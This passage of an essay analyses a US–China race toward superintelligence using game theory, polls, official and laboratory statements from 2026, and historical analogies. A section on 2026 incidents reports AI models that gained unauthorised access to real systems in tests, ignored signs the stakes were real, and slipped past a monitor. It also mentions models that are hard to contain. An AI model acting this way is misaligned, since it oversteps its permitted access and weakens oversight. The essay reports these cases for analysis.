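There is much less evidence about Chinese beliefs, and nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of Chinese officials or AI researchers. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) describes the nearest substitute, a survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Four in five agreed that AI would do more good than harm. They ranked AI lowest among possible threats to humanity's existence, but about 61% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Some of these students may later advise the government, but their views in 2024 are weak evidence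 of what it believes now.

The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers and the public as highly optimistic about AI. Some of this optimism may reflect limits on what people can say, since the government promotes AI as a source of growth and censors have removed posts about self-driving car accidents.

Some prominent Chinese scientists are openly worried about AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term. Zeng also argued for putting safety first in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator. The interview appeared in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. MIRI compiled its memo to show that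 China is willing to cooperate, so it collects encouraging statements rather than sampling Chinese opinion.

If Chinese leaders are more optimistic than American leaders, the two states could be in the lopsided position described earlier, in which one fears a race and the other sees little reason to stop. The evidence is too weak to say whether Chinese leaders are more optimistic.

### What the American public wants

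The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the best-known poll on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until someone proves it safe and controllable. The full results, in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30% chose "never", which leaves about 34% who chose to wait for proof. People often quote the 64% figure as if everyone in it were waiting for proof.

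Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI. It said that such systems might outmanoeuvre human organisations, and that many researchers think superhuman AI could arrive within months or weeks of expert-level AI. It also said that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Although it mentioned both sides, reading it may have left respondents more alarmed than the rest of the public.

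Sixty-six percent of respondents said the possibility of systems becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 59% said competition with other countries was a good reason to develop it. At least a quarter must therefore have accepted both reasons. Whether or not they wanted it, 67% expected superhuman AI to be developed. In an assurance game, that expectation alone could keep a race going.

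The 64% result shows that many Americans would prefer a world without superhuman AI, at least for now. That preference is also consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which players prefer mutual restraint to a race. Pollsters did not ask what America should do if China stopped, or if it refused to.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. This suggests that the fear of falling behind does not persuade most voters to support rapid development. However, a voter could favour careful development and still oppose any halt.

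*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 2,140 adults, conducted by the polling centre AP-NORC on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten respondents considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

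That ranking makes it plausible that most Americans put more weight on L than on V. But respondents did not have to choose between the two goals, and a government confident in its engineers would say it was pursuing both.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

People can now base their opinions about control partly on real events. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

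Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly pursued the task despite the possible harm. It found no sign that they tried to hide their actions, coordinate with other systems or pursue goals beyond the exercise. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation. In a simulation of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

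People could still stop and correct the systems, so these incidents were not losses of control in the sense used here, but they are evidence about how well developers understand what they have built. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this serious. One of its newer monitoring methods would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the incident as having no real stakes. In July the company had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, but it changed its view after further study. A developer with full records can misread its own system for weeks, so a government should be wary of an engineer's assurance that p is only 5%.

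Not all the evidence points towards a higher p. The newer models behaved better, and Anthropic thinks this is probably because of improved training. It is unclear whether such improvements would carry over to a system much more intelligent than its makers, and better behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the system can tell it is being tested.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. In some internal tests, these models have reportedly been difficult or impossible to contain or control, though they are not yet superintelligent. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

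Mills's sources have seen systems that outside researchers have not, so their fears are more informative than another poll. But they are not a random sample, and outsiders can't tell what share of the staff agrees with them. Their main worry is also not exactly the one in the game. Part of the debate is about keeping models for internal use, which would protect the public from misuse but would not stop a system from escaping its developer. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

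Even if the incidents and the staff's fears justify a higher p, they don't clearly favour holding back when a rival is already building. That choice depends on a, the extra danger from a second project, which is lower if developers' systems share the same flaws. Other companies have disclosed similar security incidents, which suggests that the flaws are shared. Evidence of shared flaws could therefore make governments keener on a mutual ban while giving each little reason to stop alone.

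### Whether public alarm brings a moratorium nearer

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see an uncontrolled superintelligence as harmful, so a stable moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume. They point to the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, the statement on extinction risk two months later, and several polls. They also cite political action, including President Biden's order on AI safety, the summit at Bletchley Park and the new government institutes for testing AI.

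Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it shows more clearly that people were concerned than that concern was rising. Where surveys repeated a question, the trend was often flat or downward. Grace and colleagues found that the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The medians on the two extinction questions they repeated did not change. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of Americans were concerned about AI causing human extinction. The Future of Life Institute cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which the figure was 37%, though the wording may have differed.

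They also say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the Future of Life Institute's 64%. The Reuters/Ipsos poll took place in May 2023, more than two years before the Institute's, and found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Someone can believe AI poses such risks and still want their own country to build superintelligence first.

The polls of 2026 do not show a steady rise either. The share saying AI was moving too fast was 63% in February (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), 71% in early May (YouGov, 2026) and 64% in September (AP-NORC). Different pollsters and wordings could explain the differences. The national security survey and the reports from laboratory staff are better evidence for Roussel and colleagues' argument than most of what they cite. Both come from people closer to the decisions, but neither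 has an earlier round to compare with.

Even a real rise in alarm might leave the game unchanged, because the breakthroughs that frighten people also make the prize look more valuable. The thresholds in the small model move only if L grows faster than V and D.

Government action on safety is ambiguous for a similar reason. A testing institute may show that officials take the danger seriously, but its purpose is usually to let development continue more safely. If it succeeds, p falls, and building alone becomes more attractive. Political support can also disappear. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Ortutay and Sanders note that he has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

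Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that concern among researchers and voters does not automatically change policy, and that leaders play political games at home as well as abroad. Public alarm probably makes it easier for an American president to sign a treaty, and makes a secret breach more embarrassing if discovered. It does much less to reassure the president about what China will do.

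## What governments and laboratories have said and done

Official statements and decisions sometimes provide answers that are missing from polls. Politicians often discuss what would happen if a rival pursued superintelligence. They rarely say what they would do if the rival stopped, and only that would show whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

### American statements

At a July 2025 event called "Winning the AI Race", President Trump said that America had started the race and was "going to win it", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). In spring 2026 his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that losing in AI would mean "game over".

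Bessent's remark about defeat corresponds to a very large D in the small model, where D is the loss a state suffers if its rival alone controls a superintelligence. A large D gives a state a reason to race if its rival is already racing. But D does not affect the choice between building alone and mutual restraint, so a government could sincerely say "game over" in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's promise sounds more like a wish to win for its own sake. However, nobody was offering to call off the race in July 2025, and a leader who would have preferred not to race could still promise to win.

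By November 2026 Trump was saying of superintelligence, "It may be too super," according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). The remark sounds like a fear of losing control, but the administration's vocabulary makes it hard to interpret. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, after a summit in September, the White House said Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An American official who mentions super intelligence may therefore mean the chatbots and drones that exist today.

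Some people in Washington have warned about loss of control more plainly. In testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) described the race as "humanity against time and our own creation". But witnesses don't speak for the government, and Beall also warned that a hostile nation's superintelligence would be especially dangerous, an argument that people who favor racing also make.

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord suggests that the White House expects these measures to cause little delay, because it would probably have asked China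 for something similar first if it thought they would make it lose the race. The accord isn't restraint in the sense of the simple games, because a company with an auditor can still build a superintelligence.

American policy on chips harms China more. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes Bessent as saying that a technological lead is America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Limiting a rival's chips makes sense in nearly all the games. It helps a state whether it wants to win or fears losing, and it would even help one that wanted a ban, since a rival with fewer chips needs longer to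 build anything in secret.

### Chinese statements

On the same day as the new chip restrictions, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose aims conflict with human expectations and could endanger humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks no Chinese outlet of such authority has used stronger words about existential risk. Others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean an "intelligence burst".

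The article does not call for slowing down, whatever its authority. It is evidence that people close to the Party leadership consider a loss of control possible and very harmful, but it doesn't show how likely they think it is. In the small model, a state's estimate of that likelihood determines whether it would cheat on a ban or keep it.

Other officials have put different dangers first. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that warned mainly that deepfakes and influence operations could ruin social stability. It put cyber threats second and did not mention human extinction, according to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026). China had just dismissed a week of American warnings as "fearmongering". Yet The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, notes that Chinese policymakers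 had already been preparing for some of the same risks. The dismissal and the preparations are consistent if officials see loss of control as one hazard among many and think ordinary regulation can manage it.

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If the Chinese government shares this outlook, it sees neither the prize of superintelligence nor the catastrophe, so it isn't yet playing the game described here. Its present conduct would then be a poor guide to what it will do once it sees both.

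Some Americans want to hasten that moment. Smith (2026) writes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, "We need to make CHINA properly scared." The earlier results on differing beliefs imply that it matters what scares China. If Chinese leaders come to fear only American systems, they will have no new reason to hold back their own.

China also has reason to distrust a deal with a stronger partner. Beijing sees the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke's later column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). In the column, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wonders whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to meet the type of risk that worries Americans, and says Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". Experts interviewed in January for Tuquero's *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (2026) said that Chinese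 models were only a few months behind but that America had a commanding lead in chips, and a freeze might preserve both gaps.

The small model shows how much this could matter. It counts mutual restraint as 0 for both states, but the state that is behind may value a freeze at less than that. Suppose it puts the cost of staying behind at 1. Building alone is then better for it than a mutual freeze as long as

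(1 − p)V − pL > −1.

For a fearful state with V = 1 and L = 10, the solo threshold doubles from 9.1% to 18.2%. If both states put the chance of losing control at 15% and trusted each other to keep a ban, the leader would keep it but the laggard would break it, because only the leader likes the status quo.

The leader could try to make a freeze more attractive, for example by offering access to better chips. But in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say that the United States should not even consider trading chips for limits on China's open-source models. They also say that Anthropic let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use its Claude Mythos model to harden their systems against attack. A Chinese think tank asked for access, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused.

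In a blog post that went viral in September, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models "would develop all the same", and that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He added that he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply. Liu clearly sees building as his best response to rivals who build. But the loss he fears is that of his career, and he doesn't say whether he would stop if everyone else did.

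### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Bessent spoke of a protocol on "best practices" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Fears of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda before the September summit in Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At the summit, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. But Trump had said that day that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

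If Trump was right about both governments, they may have been in deadlock, where each prefers racing over mutual restraint. Advocates and opponents of racing both tend to overlook this possibility and argue about whether rivals could trust each other to keep an agreement, when the rivals may not want one. A safety channel would still help both states in deadlock, because they could use it to explain an accident before it starts a war.

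Trump and Xi still sounded far apart in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) attributes Trump's objection to concern about innovation.

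The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". This need not contradict what he said in Shenzhen, since a government can reject global rules and still accept a deal with one rival. But he gave few details, and *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (Ordoñez, 2026) reports few results beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues. jacquesthibs reports that China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little. Russian President Vladimir Putin also met the two leaders in China, and Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) mentions agreements on energy and nuclear risks.

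Bessent described one guardrail to CNBC. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition".

That last remark limits what we can learn from the agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a similar case from 2024, when Xi and President Biden both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each leader thought the policy was good for his own country whatever the other did, and the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. Restraint was probably the dominant strategy for both here, and the same may be true of human involvement in military operations. Whether either would give up superintelligence is a different question, because the rival might gain a great deal from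 being the only one to have it.

MacCarthy and Schonander want the whole AI dialogue to work in this parallel way. Technical experts from each side would share methods for testing models and reducing risks, and neither side would restrain development "only because the other side agrees to do it as well". They think the two governments trust each other too little to negotiate. A meeting in Geneva in May 2024 drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

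Their approach suits problems that each side would benefit from fixing even if the other did not. It rules out the bargain that an assurance game needs, in which each state holds back because the other does. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, instead wants agreements that modestly constrain both countries. Parallel talks could still help indirectly. If Chinese engineers used a shared test and found that they could not control their own model, their government might raise its estimate of the danger enough to make a reciprocal deal possible.

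The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expects them to discuss tariffs. After the September summit, analysts said the two countries shared a risk but that competition loomed, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

### Laboratories that slow down

AI companies face rivals too, and have recently said more than governments about when they would stop. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed more than that, he warned, Chinese projects could pull ahead and then militarily dominate democracies. According to a photo caption in the Straits Times version of Thorbecke's September column, the proposal won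 rare agreement from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

If the lead is only a few months, Amodei's rule allows a pause of only a few months. A leader that uses its lead for safety and still finishes first has built more carefully without accepting the sucker's payoff. Under the rule, Amodei would keep building if a long pause meant falling behind. The rule also seems to imply that American companies could slow down indefinitely if the Chinese projects stopped, because the lead would no longer be shrinking. The companies would take that opportunity to slow down if they were in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would keep building in order to win.

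Bauschard warns that a very large American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and so provoke an attack on Taiwan or on the American AI effort. A lead big enough to allow a long pause might therefore be dangerous to hold.

Arguments like Amodei's depend on a prediction about China. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a version he often hears: America must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Someone in an assurance game could make this argument in good faith. But if they came to believe that China would slow down and then found a new reason to keep going, that would show China had never been the real obstacle.

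OpenAI has paused some of its training twice. In August 2026, in an article on OpenAI's plan to rewrite its safety rules, Axios reported that the company had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

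If restraint were dominant for OpenAI, it would have stayed stopped until it was confident of controlling much more capable systems, whatever its rivals did. It resumed after 11 days. The pause fits better with a company that wants to keep building and has found a fault it can fix. Even a company determined to win should sometimes pause for this reason. Under the fearful states' payoffs, coming first instead of second adds 5 and losing control subtracts 10. A pause that cuts the chance of losing control by one percentage point therefore raises the expected payoff by about 0.1, which makes it worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of coming first by more than about two points. An 11-day pause could be worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or even deadlock.

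Companies could pause training without interrupting sales. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by the writer Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause explains that companies could keep running the models people already use. A long pause would eventually hurt a company whose rivals released better models, but a short one may cost it little revenue.

Public scrutiny may also have played a part. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying in a post that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had 170 million views when Smith reproduced it a few days later. OpenAI's first pause came before the resignation. The second began 11 days after it, but the research model's internet access is enough to explain that pause. Pressure may have made OpenAI more willing to pause, or only to disclose that it had done so.

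On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) also reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

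That statement does not show which game they are in, because a player in any of these games would prefer no superintelligence to one that escapes. The proposal is more informative because, if it is sincere, Altman and Brockman prefer mutual limits to a free race, which rules out deadlock. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also want mutual limits, as long as somebody enforces them. A company near the front might also want limits because they would stop others from overtaking it.

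The suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Within a week, two companies that both favoured pacing had disagreed about what to measure. Fearon expects this sort of bargaining before anyone can enforce an agreement.

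### Stopping first

One recent dispute is over whether a laboratory should stop when it expects its rivals to continue. Alexander's post *Against SURA* criticises a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which companies that take the alignment problem seriously must stop even if the race goes on without them, their employees should quit, and a country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on its own.

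Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts it will happen. His fallback is Plan C, in which the more careful companies try to stay ahead and use their lead for safety work. He thinks persuading only those companies to stop would ruin Plan C. In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second.

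This is unusually complete evidence of one person's preferences. Alexander prefers mutual restraint to everything else, but if others race, he wants the careful companies to race too. A player in an assurance game has the same preferences. His pessimism about Plan A is a belief about other people, and it could change even if his preferences stayed the same.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sides with Alexander, arguing that companies can adopt burdensome safety measures only if they have a lead, and that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Someone who believes that will see less benefit in stopping now than Alexander's critics do.

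Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks Plan C is hard to tell apart from ordinary racing. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with the openly nationalistic argument that America should win. He finds the tone very different but says the two plans "amount to basically the exact same thing", since in both the good side accelerates to stay ahead of the bad. In game-theoretic terms, the best reply is the same under both plans even though the motives differ.

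Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander has attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one laboratory announces that it has stopped its capability research and moves the staff to alignment and products. If others don't follow, it resumes. The laboratory can first define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone, and then adapt the definition as other companies and countries join.

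A company could instead promise to stop if the others do. Alexander treats such a promise as easier to obtain than a pause. Irving disagrees, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

A short pause is a way to find out whether others will follow, with little lost if they don't. If the fearful states at p = 20% would both race unless one stopped first, each would get −4.56 from racing. A state that stops for good gets 0 if its rival follows and −5.20 if it doesn't, so it needs at least a 12% chance that the rival will follow. If it can instead stop briefly, losing 0.1, and rejoin the race if its rival doesn't follow, a chance of just over 2% is enough. The loss from pausing would be larger if Decker is right about how quickly trailing companies catch up.

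The pause can fail for a more basic reason if the chance of losing control is only 5%. If the rival stopped too, the first state could then build alone for a payoff of 0.45, so the rival would want inspections or penalties before it stopped. A trial pause can therefore start cooperation in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it could at most lead to an enforced agreement.

Mowshowitz accepts that preparing for both plans makes sense for the world as a whole, but he doubts that pauses and resignations would damage Plan C as much as Alexander fears. He is unsure of the overall effect and expects moderate versions to help even if a global pause never happens.

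Restraint can also have costs that do not come from losing a race. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, strongly favours building the ability to stop. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that people who reject restraint while admitting that survival might require it have a plan that amounts to "our plan is to die". Yet the essay describes several ways in which a real agreement could go wrong:

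- Algorithms are harder to monitor than chips. As they improve, whatever computing power escapes the agreement becomes more useful, which could limit how long the agreement lasts.
- It is simpler to halt all progress than to approve safe steps. An international body that judged each step might need access to the participants' algorithms and other secrets.
- Control over AI could become concentrated in a few hands, especially if the agreement also allows safety research and further progress.
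- A badly designed agreement could give ground to authoritarian states or cause a political backlash. It could also let progress build up and then arrive faster than society can adapt.

In the small model, drawbacks like these lower R, the payoff from mutual restraint. A government might also refuse to sign a ban because it fears a powerful international authority, even if it has no wish to build a superintelligence alone. To outsiders, that refusal would look the same as a plan to cheat.

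### Why conduct fits several games

Like the race itself, most of the friendlier kinds of conduct fit more than one game.

| What an observer might see | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game without trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep building | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both sincerely want mutual limits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both accept inspectors to enforce a ban | No | Yes | Yes |
| One stays stopped once its rival has stopped, though it could cheat unseen | No | No | Yes |

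A state that would cheat on a ban if nobody checked still has reason to accept inspectors, because they would also stop its rival from cheating. Accepting inspectors therefore shows that a state prefers a ban to a race, but not that it would keep the ban without them.

No major rival has stopped, so nobody has yet seen the conduct in the last row. The evidence so far should therefore change few minds. Suppose an observer thinks a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game are equally likely, and expects distrustful states to race every time in the first and nine times in ten in the second. Seeing a race should raise the observer's estimate for the prisoner's dilemma only from 50% to 53%.

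The race is only weak evidence against the idea that restraint is already the dominant strategy for both governments. They are letting companies build today's AI, but either might still plan to stop before superintelligence. The best evidence for deadlock is Trump's claim in September that both sides wanted to leave things as they were. His talk of joint guardrails two months later is evidence against deadlock, if he meant it.

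Statements are especially weak evidence of which game is being played when the speaker would benefit from making them in either one. China gives up little by Xi's call for human control while America is ahead, and the call also suits a government that wants political control of technology at home. An American president who warns of defeat can use the warning to justify spending and resist regulation. Thorbecke notes that Anthropic warned investors of the danger of human extinction in its prospectus, but a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list every serious risk.

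Private records could be more useful. A cabinet paper that compared all four outcomes would show whether a government preferred mutual restraint to winning alone. The British memorandum of 1903 never considered that question. Without such a record, a trial pause like Irving's may be the most informative experiment available. If one laboratory stopped and a second followed, neither could cite the other as a reason to continue, so what each did next would show what it wanted.

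## Earlier dangers that threatened their own makers

No state has yet had to decide whether to build a superintelligence, but governments and scientists have faced similar decisions about other technologies that might have ruined whoever used them. The cases below differ in what a state could gain by acting alone, how likely it thought it was to harm itself, and whether its rivals agreed.

| Danger | Gain from acting alone | Expected harm to oneself | Did rivals agree? | What followed |
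|---|---|---|---|---|
| An atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere | Very large in wartime | Negligible, according to most of the physicists | Neither side knew the other's view | The United States tested the bomb |
| Biological weapons | Small for a state with nuclear weapons | Uncertain | Apparently not | The United States stopped, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded |
| Nuclear winter after a first strike | Large, if the strike disarmed the enemy | Disputed | Partly | Arsenals shrank, for several reasons |
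| Mirror bacteria | Small | Severe | No rival has appeared | Scientists held back |

### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists met under Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that a bomb would heat the air more than anything ever had on Earth. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the resulting fear that the heat might start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air or the sea and that the reaction would spread around the world.

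Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy heated neighbouring nuclei enough, they would fuse too. But very hot air also loses energy, because its electrons emit radiation that escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than radiation carries it away.

The physicists compared the two rates and exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In a 1946 report, written a year after the first bomb exploded, three of them assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough, and that each fusion releases as much energy as possible. Even so, at 11 billion kelvins, hundreds of times hotter than a bomb, fusion would supply only a thousandth of the energy lost, according to *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020). At about ten times that temperature, the loss would be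 only 1.6 times the gain, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that far. The three physicists called a chain reaction in air impossible, but recommended more work because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation in which Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior, said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb laboratory's theoretical division, denied that there had ever been such a probability and said ignition was "simply impossible".

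If Compton did set that limit, his solo threshold in the small model would be three in a million, which means he thought the catastrophe was about 333,000 times as bad as having the weapon first was good. For the fearful states, it is only ten times as bad.

Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, told 80,000 Hours that the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of ignition at 10%, because the calculations might have missed something. The figure is doubtful, since according to Yiu the bets Fermi offered before the test were a joke, and Ellsberg knew of nobody else who put the risk that high.

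But Fermi's reason was good. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. Ord points out that they had worked on this calculation for much longer than the wartime physicists had worked on ignition, and he doubts that the earlier group had the risk under control.

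The danger that worried Teller came from the laws of physics, so a German bomb would have been just as likely to ignite the air as a similar American one. In the small model, this is the case where a, the extra danger from a second project, is 0. A government that was sure Germany would explode a bomb anyway could not have reduced the danger by holding back, unless it also persuaded the Germans to stop.

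The Germans had a similar fear. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not rule out a fission reaction running out of control. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth might become a glowing star under his rule. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that this fear was a factor in Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb. But Speer had also told Hitler that a bomb would probably take too long to affect the war, and Yiu attributes the decision largely to logistics, so the story is poor evidence that fear of catastrophe stopped anyone.

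The Americans began their project because they assumed Germany was building a bomb. By autumn 1944, Ellsberg says, the British had concluded that there was no German programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat heard this and left the project. The others stayed, though most of them probably didn't know. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July. No rival was close to having a bomb at that point, so the United States could have waited without being overtaken.

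The test still had a purpose, since the war with Japan continued and some officials wanted to impress the Soviet Union. Most of the physicists thought the air could not ignite, so they were not knowingly risking the world. But the project continued after the race that had justified it was over, and a superintelligence project might do the same.

Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project checked the calculations. Ellsberg knows of no evidence that anyone told senior officials in Washington about even a small risk. Ord argues that the scientists were vulnerable to wishful thinking because the bomb would benefit their country, and that one nation arguably should not have decided for everyone. Even in secret, a second team could have worked on the problem independently, or a "red team" could have looked for the best arguments against going ahead.

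Physicists could work out from a few reaction rates the risk that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable calculation for whether people could control a superintelligence.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to make the same promise.

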